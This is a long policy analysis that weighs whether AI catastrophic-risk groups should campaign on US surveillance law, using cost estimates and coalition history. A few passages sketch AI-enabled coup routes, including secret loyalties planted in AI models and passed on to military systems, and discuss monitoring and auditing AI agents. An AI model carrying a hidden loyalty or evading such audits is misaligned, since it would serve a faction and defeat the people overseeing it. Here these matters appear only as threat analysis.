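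Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the work and all the fighting. But the ruler would then also have less need to watch the public. Surveillance probably matters most before that point, while a government still depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the effects of advanced AI, cites these refusals in its 2026 agenda, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A president with good enough surveillance might have identified the unreliable commanders and replaced them beforehand.

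Not every seizure of power would go this way. Hadshar also wrote a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and the profile describes several ways a small group could quickly take over a country. Officials could have military AI trained to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which later models used by the army might inherit. A group with a big lead in hacking could take control of another country's military systems. None of these plans requires phone records, and a warrant requirement would not hinder them.

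Forethought thinks tools for private communication would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology but could matter a lot if checks on government erode slowly. The same is presumably true of surveillance law, so a group that mainly fears a sudden coup should probably work on military AI instead of surveillance.

People who take the general danger seriously still disagree about its size. Forethought considers the risk from government use of AI "similarly important" to the risk from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris has rated AI-enabled totalitarianism at least a tenth as important as the risks he works on, according to *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an entry in an AI safety FAQ. Both estimates cover more than surveillance, so an estimate for surveillance alone would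 have to be smaller.

It is hard to say how much smaller, but Forethought's list of priorities gives some idea. The list starts with laws on general-purpose AI in the military and on autonomous weapons, which only a Defense Department directive now governs. To make oversight possible, Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI and automatically report suspicious behavior by AI systems to a body such as the intelligence court. It also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to talk to Congress, and AI developers to write rules for how their models should behave in government, including a rule against helping with coups.

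Only two sentences of this discuss surveillance law, and their example is the data broker loophole. None of it mentions facial recognition, spyware or immigration enforcement. Forethought also prefers safeguards that don't slow the government's adoption of AI much, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. So even an organization that ranks this danger alongside misalignment has picked out only half of one test campaign.

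### Whether today's rules will last and a campaign can change them

Surveillance programs tend to persist, which is a reason to start a campaign early. Section 702 dates from 2008, and collection under it continued this year even after the law lapsed. The 2022 paper on existential risk factors adds another reason. If stable democracies already fail to meet their own surveillance standards, they may do worse with more powerful tools.

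The rules on how agencies use a program change more often. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, and CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the resulting numbers. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans is still far below its 2022 level, but it rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. That is an increase of about a third, though official statistics describe it as slight, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, so if campaigners win a warrant requirement in the next one, they may soon have to defend it.

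A more basic worry is that someone trying to end democracy will not obey a surveillance law. This seems right about the last stage of a takeover. Before that, the law still gives officials, judges and companies grounds to refuse, and a ruler who has to break it openly may lose supporters. But the objection affects which laws are worth having. A ban on building a database is harder to reverse than a rule about who may search an existing one, because if the next government dropped the ban, it would still have to collect the data from scratch.

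Forethought is fairly optimistic about changing the law. Congress passes bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and adding a provision to one of these is easier than passing a new law. Scandals also help, as when FISA followed the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s inquiry into abuses by intelligence agencies.

The annual bills can also work against reformers, as the current plan to put Section 702 in the defense bill shows. But blocking votes on reform did not prevent the law from lapsing in June, and Sledge says the warrant question cuts across party lines. A change in the law therefore looks possible, but that doesn't show that one more organization would make it more likely.

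Campaigning against concentrated power could also backfire. Hadshar warns that publicity may give ideas to the people most likely to act on them, and advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly. This is a reason to be careful with detailed writing about coups, but a much weaker reason to avoid a letter about data brokers, since a would-be dictator would learn nothing new from it.

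### Loss of control over AI

Many people in frontier-risk groups worry mainly about a different catastrophe, in which people can't stop a misaligned AI system. Surveillance law has little effect on this danger. If Congress closed the data broker loophole, AI companies would train and test their models as before. The FAQ entry that quotes Shlegeris makes the general point that preventing misuse isn't enough, because well-meaning people could still cause an existential catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system.

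Forethought makes the converse point that alignment is not sufficient either, because a perfectly aligned AI that loyally served someone staging a coup would also be catastrophic. Both claims seem correct, so a group has to choose which of the two dangers it exists to prevent.

The risk of an AI-enabled coup partly overlaps with the risk of losing control of AI. Anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with a great deal of power, and would probably get rid of the people who might notice it misbehaving. Preventing the coup would therefore also prevent one way of losing control. But there are more direct ways to reduce both risks, such as the alignment audits Hadshar suggests, which could reveal whether someone had tampered with a model's goals. A group that cares mostly about loss of control would do better to press for these audits than for a warrant requirement.

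Hadshar considers it unclear whether concentrated power would make other AI risks better or worse on balance. Some people might think it would make the world safer, because a single AI developer would have no competitors to race against and fewer people would have access to technology that could be used to make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that there are other ways to manage those risks.

### The mission test and the four campaigns

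Before taking a position on a surveillance law or contract, an organization can write down the catastrophe it wants to prevent, the steps that lead there from the present, and which of those steps the law or contract would change. If nobody can name such a step, the campaign isn't part of the mission, though it may still be a good cause.

A slow slide into dictatorship might begin with agencies gathering records on most of the population and using AI to combine them and pick out people who organize opposition. Officials would then stop those people with prosecutions, audits, deportation or threats. Courts and elections would no longer restrain the government, and eventually AI would replace the soldiers and officials who could have refused to go along.

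The table applies the test for a group that wants to prevent this outcome. The ratings are judgments about how each measure would work, and a reasonable person could rate most measures one step higher or lower.

| Measure | Step it would change | Fit with the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Court order for buying Americans' data | Gathering records | Good |
| Warrant to read Americans' messages under Section 702 | Picking out opponents | Fair |
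| City or state ban on police facial recognition | Picking out opponents, but only for local police | Weak |
| Limits on commercial spyware | Picking out opponents, mostly outside the leading AI powers | Weak |
| Limits on sharing other agencies' files with ICE | Gathering records | Good |
| End of one ICE contract | None, if another vendor takes over | Weak |

Campaigning against government purchases of data serves the mission well because AI makes the greatest difference to this kind of surveillance. Location records on millions of people were of limited use when analysts had to read them, but a model can now read them all. Closing the loophole that allows these purchases would leave the data with brokers, and a determined government could still demand or seize it. But the government would have to do so openly, and a broker or a judge could resist.

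The case for requiring a warrant for Section 702 searches is different because it has little to do with AI. The FBI has already misused these searches to look up the kind of people an aspiring dictator would want to know about, and a judge could refuse to authorize such searches. But the government would still have the database. The requirement would also protect only Americans, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out, although most domestic opponents of an American government are Americans.

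Campaigning against facial recognition serves the mission less well than the technology's prominence in the news might suggest. A city's ban binds that city's police, but a national takeover would more likely rely on federal forces. The best-known harm is false arrest, as in the case of Robert Williams. Better software should make false arrests less common, but it would also be more useful to a dictator, so an argument based on false arrests could weaken as the catastrophic risk grows. A law that barred police and federal agents from identifying everyone at a protest would more clearly serve the mission.

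Spyware can badly damage an opposition movement because its targets are often the journalists and organizers who hold the movement together. But the price of breaking into phones has limited spyware more than the labor of watching people has, so the argument about cheap AI labor applies less directly. Governments also buy spyware mainly when they can't build their own, and the countries with the most advanced AI generally can. If AI makes it cheap to find flaws in phones, sanctions on sellers will matter even less. The strongest mission-based case for this campaign is probably the case for a statute to replace the 2023 executive order, which any president could revoke.

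Whether a campaign against immigration surveillance passes the test depends on what it demands. ICE can arrest people, and once a government has joined agencies' records to find immigrants, it could use the same system to find anyone else. The civil rights groups that wrote to Congress in August say ICE is already monitoring its critics, but the argument about joined records would hold even if they were wrong. Limits on sharing files would change the first step toward dictatorship, much as limits on purchases would, but ending one company's contract would do so only if it also ended the work. An organization could pass the test with any view on how many people a government should deport.

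None of these laws directly controls what an AI model may do with data an agency already has, but a contract can. Barak describes OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as ruling out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans. That would restrict the step at which an agency combines records and picks people out. But the agreement doesn't cover the FBI, ICE or the rest of Homeland Security, and when he wrote, it didn't cover the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies either.

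Forethought doubts that companies can police such terms, since government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Barak is more hopeful, because mass surveillance takes so many requests that safeguards could prevent it without catching every one. Both could be right, since safeguards inside the model might not need stored data. Frontier-risk groups know more about testing models than about intelligence law, and a proposal to test these safeguards would fit their mission well.

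An organization that works only on pandemics or nuclear war would get different results, and all four campaigns would probably fail its test. It would struggle to explain how the purchase of phone records could plausibly lead to a pandemic, and some of its own policies may depend on monitoring laboratory orders. The organization could also count lasting dictatorship as a catastrophe, but its board should decide that before anyone asks it to sign a letter.

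### "This is wrong" and "this is our work"

Robert Williams's arrest was wrong whether or not facial recognition ever helps a dictator. People at catastrophic-risk organizations can think so, and can give their own money to the ACLU, without believing that their employer should campaign about it. The two judgments are easy to confuse because someone angry about an injustice can usually find some way it could help end democracy. Corruption, bad schools and failing newspapers all weaken democracy to some degree, so asking whether a problem weakens democracy doesn't much help a small staff decide what to work on.

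One way to check whether a campaign serves the mission is to ask what evidence would change the organization's mind about it. Suppose good evidence appeared that purchased data adds almost nothing to what the government can already learn from its own files. A group that supported the campaign because of the risk of dictatorship should then lose interest. If its staff would still want to continue, they probably care about privacy for its own sake. That is a respectable reason, but it differs from the one they gave their funders.

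## Estimating what a risk group would add to the campaign

A campaign can serve a group's mission and still be a poor use of its time. Suppose a group spends a year trying to close the data broker loophole. If Congress would have closed it anyway, or would have refused whatever the group did, the group's work made no difference. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a group acts and what would have happened if it hadn't.

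A risk group can easily overestimate what it adds to a coalition. If 133 groups sign a letter and the bill passes, every one of them can say that it helped, but most could probably have stayed away without changing the result. Unlike a letter, a congressional hearing has room for only a few people, so an expert who testifies usually takes the place of another witness and adds only the difference between their testimonies.

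Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, is useful for deciding who should do which work. An engineer at a frontier-risk group might need 10 hours to write a memo on what AI can infer from location data and 20 hours to write one on warrant law. A civil liberties lawyer might need 60 hours for the AI memo and 25 for the legal one. The engineer is faster at both, but could write two AI memos in the time it takes to write one legal memo. The lawyer could write less than half of an AI memo in the time a legal memo takes, so the lawyer should write about the law and the engineer about AI. A group can have very capable people and still do best to leave most of a campaign to others.

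### Staff and money already in the field

The ACLU Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports that the foundation spent $245.5 million in the year to March 2025 and employed 464 people. Of that, $71.7 million went to legal work across all the ACLU's issues. These figures exclude the ACLU itself, a separate legal entity that also lobbies. EFF (2026) reported spending $25.8 million in the year to June 2025, with 121 employees. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists expenses of $3.4 million and 23 staff.

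These totals all include work on issues other than surveillance. The ACLU Foundation divides its spending by type of work instead of by issue, and EFF reports a single program for everything it does. Only one of EPIC's four main programs is about government surveillance. If the four cost about the same, which is a guess, EPIC spends roughly $840,000 a year on that program.

Some frontier-risk groups have a lot of money too. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than EFF and EPIC together. But $26.7 million of this went to other charities as grants, and its payroll was $5.0 million, about a quarter of what EFF spends on pay and benefits. It spent another $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than EPIC's whole budget. Its spending also changes quickly from year to year. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which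 collects its tax filings, lists its 2024 expenses as $17.4 million.

Encode seems to work on a different scale. Encode AI (2025) listed $50,000 of expenses in a federal lobbying report from July 2025. These reports normally cover only three months of lobbying, so the figure isn't comparable with the others' totals, but it would pay for perhaps one or two people in Washington.

| Organization | Period | Spending | Staff |
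|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU Foundation | Year to March 2025 | $245.5 million | 464 |
| EFF | Year to June 2025 | $25.8 million | 121 |
| EPIC | 2024 | $3.4 million | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants | Payroll of $5.0 million |
| Encode AI | One report, July 2025 | $50,000, lobbying only | Not in the report |

EFF spends about $213,000 per employee and EPIC about $146,000, so a full-time surveillance campaigner might cost a risk group something like $200,000 a year, including overheads. That is less than 0.1 percent of the ACLU Foundation's spending and 0.8 percent of EFF's, but 6 percent of EPIC's. EPIC could presumably hire someone for the same money, and that person would have experienced colleagues to learn from. So a risk group that wants its own campaigner needs a reason to think this person would do something that a new EPIC employee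 would not.

The four test campaigns are not equally funded. Campaigners seek many of the limits on facial recognition in state legislatures, and the ACLU can call on an affiliate or chapter in every state. Fight for the Future works on the same issue with far fewer resources. Its charitable arm, the Fight for the Future Education Fund, had total assets of about $2.3 million in June 2025.

Experienced litigators are already challenging spyware and immigration surveillance. The lawsuits in EFF's *2025 Annual Report* include a torture victim's case against a spyware maker, which a judge allowed to proceed in August 2025, and a case against the Justice Department and Homeland Security over apps that track ICE. EFF also filed 46 friend-of-the-court briefs that year. A frontier-risk group without litigators would add very little to this work.

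### A worked example

A group can make a rough estimate from four numbers: the hours an action takes, how much it changes a bill's chance of passing, how much that bill matters compared with the group's core work, and what the same hours would achieve on the core work. The numbers below are invented, and a group should replace them with its own guesses, which have to be guesses because nobody can directly observe how one signature affected a bill.

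Suppose a frontier-risk group is deciding whether to help pass a bill that would close the data broker loophole. Its core work is on another bill, which would set safety rules for AI developers. The group thinks 2,000 hours of work, about a year's work for one person, would raise the core bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. It also thinks closing the loophole is worth a quarter as much to its mission as passing the core bill.

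Signing a letter takes 4 hours. If a letter from 133 groups raised the surveillance bill's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, the average signature added 0.0075 points. Lawmakers will hardly notice a 134th, so the group guesses that its signature would add 0.002 points, or a 1 in 50,000 chance of making the difference. Preparing an expert to testify takes 100 hours and adds half a point, because the expert can explain something the other likely witness couldn't. A full-time campaigner works 2,000 hours and adds 1 point.

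To compare these with core work, the group divides each gain by four, since the surveillance bill matters a quarter as much.

| Action | Hours | Gain for the surveillance bill | Gain divided by four | Same hours on the core bill | Value compared with core work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134th signature | 4 | 0.002 points | 0.0005 | 0.004 | One eighth |
| Expert testimony | 100 | 0.5 points | 0.125 | 0.1 | One and a quarter times |
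| Full-time campaigner | 2,000 | 1 point | 0.25 | 2 | One eighth |

Only the testimony is worth more than core work, and not by much. If a group thought the loophole mattered as much as its core bill, all three estimates would be four times as high. The testimony would then be worth five times as much as core work, but the signature and the campaigner would still be worth only half as much as core work. A group that cares only about loss of control over AI would value the surveillance bill at close to zero, so by this estimate it should do none of the three.

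The order of the three actions depends on how much an hour of each changes the surveillance bill's chances. Changing the importance of either bill can't change that order, because it affects every hour equally. The testimony comes first because we assume lawmakers wouldn't otherwise hear what the expert has to say. If they had mostly heard it already from EPIC or the ACLU, the testimony might add 0.05 points instead of 0.5, and it would be worth an eighth as much as core work, like the other two actions. So before the group agrees to supply a witness, it should try to find out who else would testify and what they would say.

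The campaigner's result depends more on how the core work is going. If the core bill is stuck, and another 2,000 hours would raise its chance of passing by only a quarter of a percentage point, the campaigner breaks even. But a group in that position should ask whether it has other core work to do.

The example counts only whether the bill passes this time, which probably undervalues the campaigner. The 2024 attempt to reform Section 702 failed, but EPIC thinks the amendments Congress considered will help in the next debate. Someone who works on the issue for years can build on a failed attempt, while a one-time witness can't. The example also leaves out the allies a group might gain and the support it might lose from one party. For a signature that takes four hours, those effects probably matter more than the time.

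### What civil liberties groups already explain

The value of testimony depends heavily on what lawmakers have already heard, and the ACLU and CDT explain surveillance technology rather well. On 16 March, only seventeen days after the government first designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, they filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in the company's case, with a brief attached. The filing lists seven people as counsel, and few frontier-risk groups could have found that many surveillance lawyers at short notice.

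Much of the brief is about how particular products work. US Special Operations Command bought one called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app, and sold the location data to military customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the US location data it bought in a separate database, but its staff needed only internal approval to search it. ACLU and CDT also give the government's reasons for thinking that *Carpenter* may not cover purchases, such as the theory that a seller can consent to the sale on behalf of the people in the data.

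EPIC made a similar case for general readers in April, listing what the government could infer from purchased data, including whether people own guns, what religion they practice and whom they associate with. A risk group that explained these basic points to Congress would mostly repeat what others had said.

The evidence about AI itself is thinner. The ACLU and CDT describe a government that buys records of the movements of thousands of phones without names attached, and they write that AI can match names to phones faster than any human. They don't give an error rate or a cost. For their wider claims about AI, they cite news reports, agency documents, the 2021 report of a national commission and an essay by Amodei. This was probably enough for their purpose of showing a court that Anthropic had spoken about a matter of public concern, but a lawmaker who doubts that AI changes much could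 reasonably ask for tests.

### Where a risk group may have an edge

Some frontier-risk groups already test AI models, so they could supply this missing evidence. A group could ask volunteers for their phones' location records, remove the names, and measure how often current models identify the owners and at what cost. Researchers have already done something similar with Hacker News accounts. In an opinion that ACLU and CDT cite, a court found that a few points from a person's location history are almost always enough to identify them, even without AI. The result might therefore disappoint campaigners, because a model might make identification cheaper without making it more accurate. That result would still be useful because the argument from mission depends on cheap labor, but the group would have to be willing to publish whatever it found.

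A risk group might also contribute to the terms on which agencies buy AI models. Civil liberties lawyers have covered the legal side. The ACLU and CDT point out that a Defense Department manual treats information as publicly available if anyone can buy it, and lets the department collect such information about Americans when it reasonably thinks this is necessary for one of its functions. But someone also has to write a stricter contract term than "any lawful use" and work out how to check that a model complies with it.

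Forethought is interested in requiring the AI systems that governments use to follow the law even when an official instructs them otherwise. It isn't yet clear which laws this should include, or how a model should decide whether an action would probably break one. Frontier-risk groups know more about these problems than most privacy lawyers. But even a perfectly law-abiding model would analyze purchased data as long as the purchases were legal, so a better contract term doesn't replace a law against buying the data.

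People who understand AI agents are also well suited to work on logging and auditing. If an agency uses thousands of AI agents, an overseer can't read everything they do and will probably need other AI systems to find the suspicious cases. According to Forethought, some people are already trying to build audits for companies that use AI labor on a large scale. Forethought would like these tools to be adapted for classified government work, and would like the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to have more capacity. Civil liberties groups have long experience of getting records from reluctant agencies, but designing the logs takes a different skill.

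Forethought also suggests a public tracker of government AI purchases and directives, supported by requests for official records. This seems a weaker choice for a risk group. Forethought supposes that watchdogs are already doing some of this work, though perhaps with important gaps. EFF runs the Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology with more than 15,000 entries. A risk group would probably do better to contribute to an existing database than start a competing one.

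Frontier-risk groups often know people who work at AI companies. Forethought proposes that researchers at these companies form a coalition and individually pledge not to support certain government uses of AI. The researchers have some bargaining power because AI companies compete hard to hire them. Staff could also tell lawmakers which safeguards are practical, a subject their employers might prefer not to discuss. But after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a lawmaker might well suspect that AI researchers who criticize government surveillance are helping their employers.

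Finally, some people at these groups have conservative or defense credentials. Brad Carson of ARI, for example, is a former Under Secretary of the Army. The campaign for warrants already has conservative supporters, including Senator Lee and Americans for Prosperity. People with defense backgrounds seem scarcer, and they may be more convincing to members of Congress who worry that reform would harm national security. But this advantage comes from particular people's backgrounds, so a group of AI researchers working on catastrophic risk wouldn't have it.

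Most of these advantages apply to government purchases of data and government use of AI. They help less in the dispute over searches of the Section 702 database, which is mainly about whether a warrant requirement would slow investigations. In the spyware campaign, a group that studies AI hacking could estimate how soon governments will be able to break into phones without buying commercial spyware. In the immigration campaign, it could examine the AI that ICE uses to find people to investigate. In a city's debate about facial recognition, it is harder to see what a frontier-risk group would know that the ACLU doesn't.

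### Whether the field lacks a particular voice

Counting the organizations in a field can make a new one look less useful than it is. Solidarity Over Surveillance, a coalition that works in several states, lists 33 partners on its website, including the NAACP, GLAAD, UnidosUS and Fight for the Future. None of them is a catastrophic-risk organization, although one of the coalition's aims is to protect dissent and privacy from AI-powered surveillance. Another civil rights group would probably persuade few lawmakers beyond those the 33 partners had already persuaded, but a group that supports military use of AI and still wants a warrant requirement might persuade some of the rest. If so, it could add more than the average member of the coalition, and the 0.002 points in the worked example would be far too low.

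The warrant requirement fell one vote short in the House in 2024, which gives this argument some support. The reformers already had many organizations behind them. They needed one more House member, perhaps one with security worries that a civil liberties group couldn't settle.

However, frontier-risk groups are now part of the campaign for warrants. Three of them signed the March letter, and ARI has since argued for reform at length. A fifth group would add less than the first did, unless it had something different to offer. A coalition may also lack a certain kind of member because such groups disagree with its aims. Solidarity Over Surveillance wants to "fight the inevitability of AI everywhere". Some frontier-risk groups would gladly support that, but a group that wants the government to adopt AI safely would not.

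Campaigners usually know which lawmakers are undecided and what would persuade them, so a risk group can ask EPIC or Demand Progress what help they need before it hires anyone. These organizations may well want another lawyer who knows FISA, in which case the risk group has little to offer. But an undecided senator might want to know what a current AI model can do with a year of phone records, and a risk group that had tested this could answer.

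## Estimating the gain in allies and credibility

The worked example covered only a group's effect on the surveillance bill. People who favor campaigning often care more about how it could help the group. Other organizations might support the group's own bills in return. Critics who think catastrophic risk is a distraction from present harm might come to trust the group. And a group that warns about concentrated power would look more consistent if it objected to a government gaining more power. A group could easily gain one of these benefits without the others, and the evidence for each would be different.

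### Votes and voices for the group's own bills

A frontier-risk group with a bill in Congress needs votes from lawmakers who rarely think about AI catastrophes. A civil liberties group can help by signing a letter supporting the bill, or by explaining it to a senator who already trusts that group. It might do this to return a favor, but more often it probably does so because the two staffs have worked together before and answer each other's calls.

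A small favor in return is enough to justify signing one surveillance letter. In the worked example, four hours of core work added 0.004 points to the core bill's chance of passing, while signing a surveillance letter was worth only 0.0005, so allies would have to supply the other 0.0035. If one more signature on a letter for the core bill is worth between 0.002 and 0.0075 points, as we assumed for the surveillance bill, signing is worth the time once it brings in one or two organizations that would otherwise have stayed away. A full-time campaigner would have to bring in 1.75 points' worth of help, or more than 230 signatures even at the higher value. Letters won't provide that, so the campaigner would have to win over someone like a committee chair.

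A list of allies who signed is poor evidence of a gain, because many of them would have signed anyway. Stronger evidence would be an organization that declined to support a safety bill, worked with the risk group on surveillance, and then supported nearly the same bill the next year. Before joining a campaign, a group can write down which organizations' support it hopes to win, then ask them afterwards why they did or didn't give it.

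### The coalition against preemption

The main example of frontier-risk groups finding allies is the fight over preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Encode and three children's and youth groups had just organized a letter against this provision from 77 organizations, according to Common Sense Media (2025), one of the three. Separately, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led a letter from more than 50 civil rights groups (Axios, *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*, 2025), and the Federation of American Scientists (2025) published its own statement. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

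Sneha Revanur of Encode described the coalition to 80,000 Hours as strange bedfellows. It included religious and family conservatives, mothers who had lost children to AI companions, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who didn't want software to clone their voices. They all opposed the same provision, and Revanur thinks such opposition is much easier to organize than support for a bill. One of her colleagues runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, and ARI helped coordinate. Without that work, she says, many of these groups would never have found each other. She also points out that the supporters of preemption couldn't agree on what should replace the state laws.

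A coalition like this lets a lawmaker choose the objection that suits the audience. While the Senate was considering the provision, the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collected short objections from ten organizations, starting with the National Conference of State Legislatures, which complained about federal overreach and children's privacy. The risk groups also got a little of their own message into other groups' letters. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to the Senate on 25 June, is mostly about discrimination, children and deepfakes. But its signers, who included organizations of dance companies and nurses, also warned that unregulated AI could help someone produce biological weapons.

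The 99–1 count makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. The more important event came the day before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned her compromise with Cruz and said it would leave children and creators exposed. That fits Revanur's account, since child-safety groups and musicians were in the coalition. But Tennessee already had a law against voice cloning, and Blackburn had worked on children's online safety for years, so she may not have needed much persuading.

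Many others opposed the moratorium. Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, collected objections from 40 state attorneys general of both parties and more than 50 New York legislators, and Senator Josh Hawley objected on federalism grounds. State officials have an obvious reason to defend state laws, and no one had to recruit them. The coalition probably mattered, but nobody can say whether the moratorium would have survived if the frontier-risk groups had not joined the coalition.

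It has at least lasted. Republicans tried preemption again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and more than 250 organizations signed a letter against putting it in the defense bill (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Congress has still not passed a preemption statute.

### Whether surveillance work built the coalition

The dates rule out most of the connection, because the Senate voted more than eight months before the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the surveillance letter of March 2026. Encode's work with the ACLU of Massachusetts on facial recognition in 2021 may have helped with introductions, but Revanur attributes the trust between the groups to about a year of fighting preemption together.

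Groups also did not have to support surveillance reform to join. The June 2025 letter contains no demand about government surveillance, and its signers said they would disagree with each other about other parts of the budget bill. Groups from all four test campaigns signed it: EPIC and the Brennan Center, which want warrants; Fight for the Future, which opposes police facial recognition; Access Now, which works on spyware; and the National Immigration Law Center. They opposed preemption for their own reasons, so a risk group did not need to sign anything on surveillance to win them over.

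Any influence more likely ran the other way. About 35 of the 133 organizations that signed Demand Progress's *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) had also signed the June 2025 letter, which Demand Progress organized too. Encode was the only frontier-risk group that signed both. Demand Progress presumably had Encode on its contact list by then, and may have invited it to sign the 2026 document because of the fight over preemption.

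A letter of 21 May 2026 gives a rough check on whether signing the March letter on surveillance brought anything in return. Tech Oversight (2026) and 46 other organizations, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, urged Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to withdraw from talks on a bill that would preempt some state laws. Eleven of the 47 had signed the March letter. The ACLU, EFF, EPIC, the Brennan Center and CDT did not sign the May letter, but that doesn't mean they were indifferent. EPIC has argued against every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Because EPIC was already doing this before any frontier-risk group signed a letter on Section 702, there was little left to gain from EPIC on this issue.

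There may be more to gain on bills that impose safety rules on AI developers, because most civil liberties groups have no settled position on them and some will have objections. Nobody has tested this. The frontier-risk groups have worked on Section 702 for less than a year, and the first test will probably be a federal safety bill in 2027.

### Research on diverse coalitions

Political scientists mostly find that unlikely allies do better than likely ones. Geoffrey Lorenz, in *Prioritized Interests* (2020), examined the positions that interest groups took on thousands of bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different kinds of interest. Once he accounted for this diversity, the number of supporters and their campaign contributions didn't predict whether a committee would take up a bill. Maraam Dwidar (2022)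 compared coalitions' comments on proposed federal regulations with the final rules, and found that agencies were more receptive to coalitions whose members were different kinds of organization. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), which looks closely at the lobbying over the 1996 welfare law, suggests that lawmakers are unsure how much support a proposal has, and treat an alliance of groups that normally disagree as evidence that the support is broad.

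These correlations may overstate how much a diverse coalition helps a bill. Some bills have broad appeal, so they attract supporters of every kind and also get through committee, and the supporters may have had little to do with it. Organizations also prefer to spend their time on bills that a committee chair already favors. Separating these explanations would require varying the coalition while keeping the bill the same, for example by telling randomly chosen congressional offices about different sets of supporters.

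The studies also look at who supports a bill, but a risk group deciding about surveillance needs to know whether helping an organization with one bill makes it more likely to support another. A group could accept all of Lorenz's results and still doubt that signing a letter on data brokers will get EPIC to support the group's AI safety bill.

If diversity matters more than numbers, though, another progressive organization would add little, because frontier-risk groups already work with unions, civil rights groups and child-safety groups. The campaign for warrants includes organizations they meet less often. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, signed the March letter, as did the Due Process Institute, which works on criminal justice with both parties. The campaigns on facial recognition and immigration draw more of their members from groups that frontier-risk groups already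 know. But libertarians who distrust government surveillance often distrust government regulation of companies too, so although they would be very useful supporters of an AI safety bill, they are among the least likely to support one.

### What a broad alliance costs

Allies also limit what a group can accept. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues this in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay about the political money that AI company employees may soon spend. His example is the bill that Trahan had been negotiating with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

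They released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required developers of the most capable models to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, protected whistleblowers, and set up independent organizations to check developers' claims. It would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Leicht adds that it would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models. So even a group that cared only about catastrophic risk had to weigh the draft's safety measures against its limits on state regulation.

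Most of the frontier-risk groups didn't treat it as a difficult decision. ARI was already running advertisements in Trahan's district when the draft came out. MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* reported that the campaign cost six figures and that one advertisement showed 1960s civil rights demonstrations and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". ARI, Encode, Demand Progress and others had also gathered more than 4,000 signatures on a petition in Massachusetts.

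Leicht thinks the groups' success in 2025 trapped them. To defeat the moratorium, they had joined an alliance so broad that its members agreed on little except opposing preemption. Unions and child-safety groups would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk, so the alliance was good at blocking bills but "can't be reoriented easily". A statement by the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supports his view. MeriTalk quoted her as saying that she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but wouldn't accept any attempt to tie the states' hands.

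Leicht doesn't think the draft would have passed anyway. He worries about the next lawmaker who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition about privacy or copyright, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan. He says he liked the draft, which may have influenced his view, but the worry seems reasonable.

Encode and ARI had explained their position before the essay appeared, and they gave reasons beyond keeping allies happy. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, just as new harms were emerging. He had also argued that Congress had many ways to pass safeguards without overriding state laws. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that advocates' leverage in Congress comes from state laws, so they should accept preemption only in return for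 something stronger than the states already have. She wanted more money for CAISI, which the draft offered, but she also wanted to go beyond the auditing bill that Illinois legislators had just passed.

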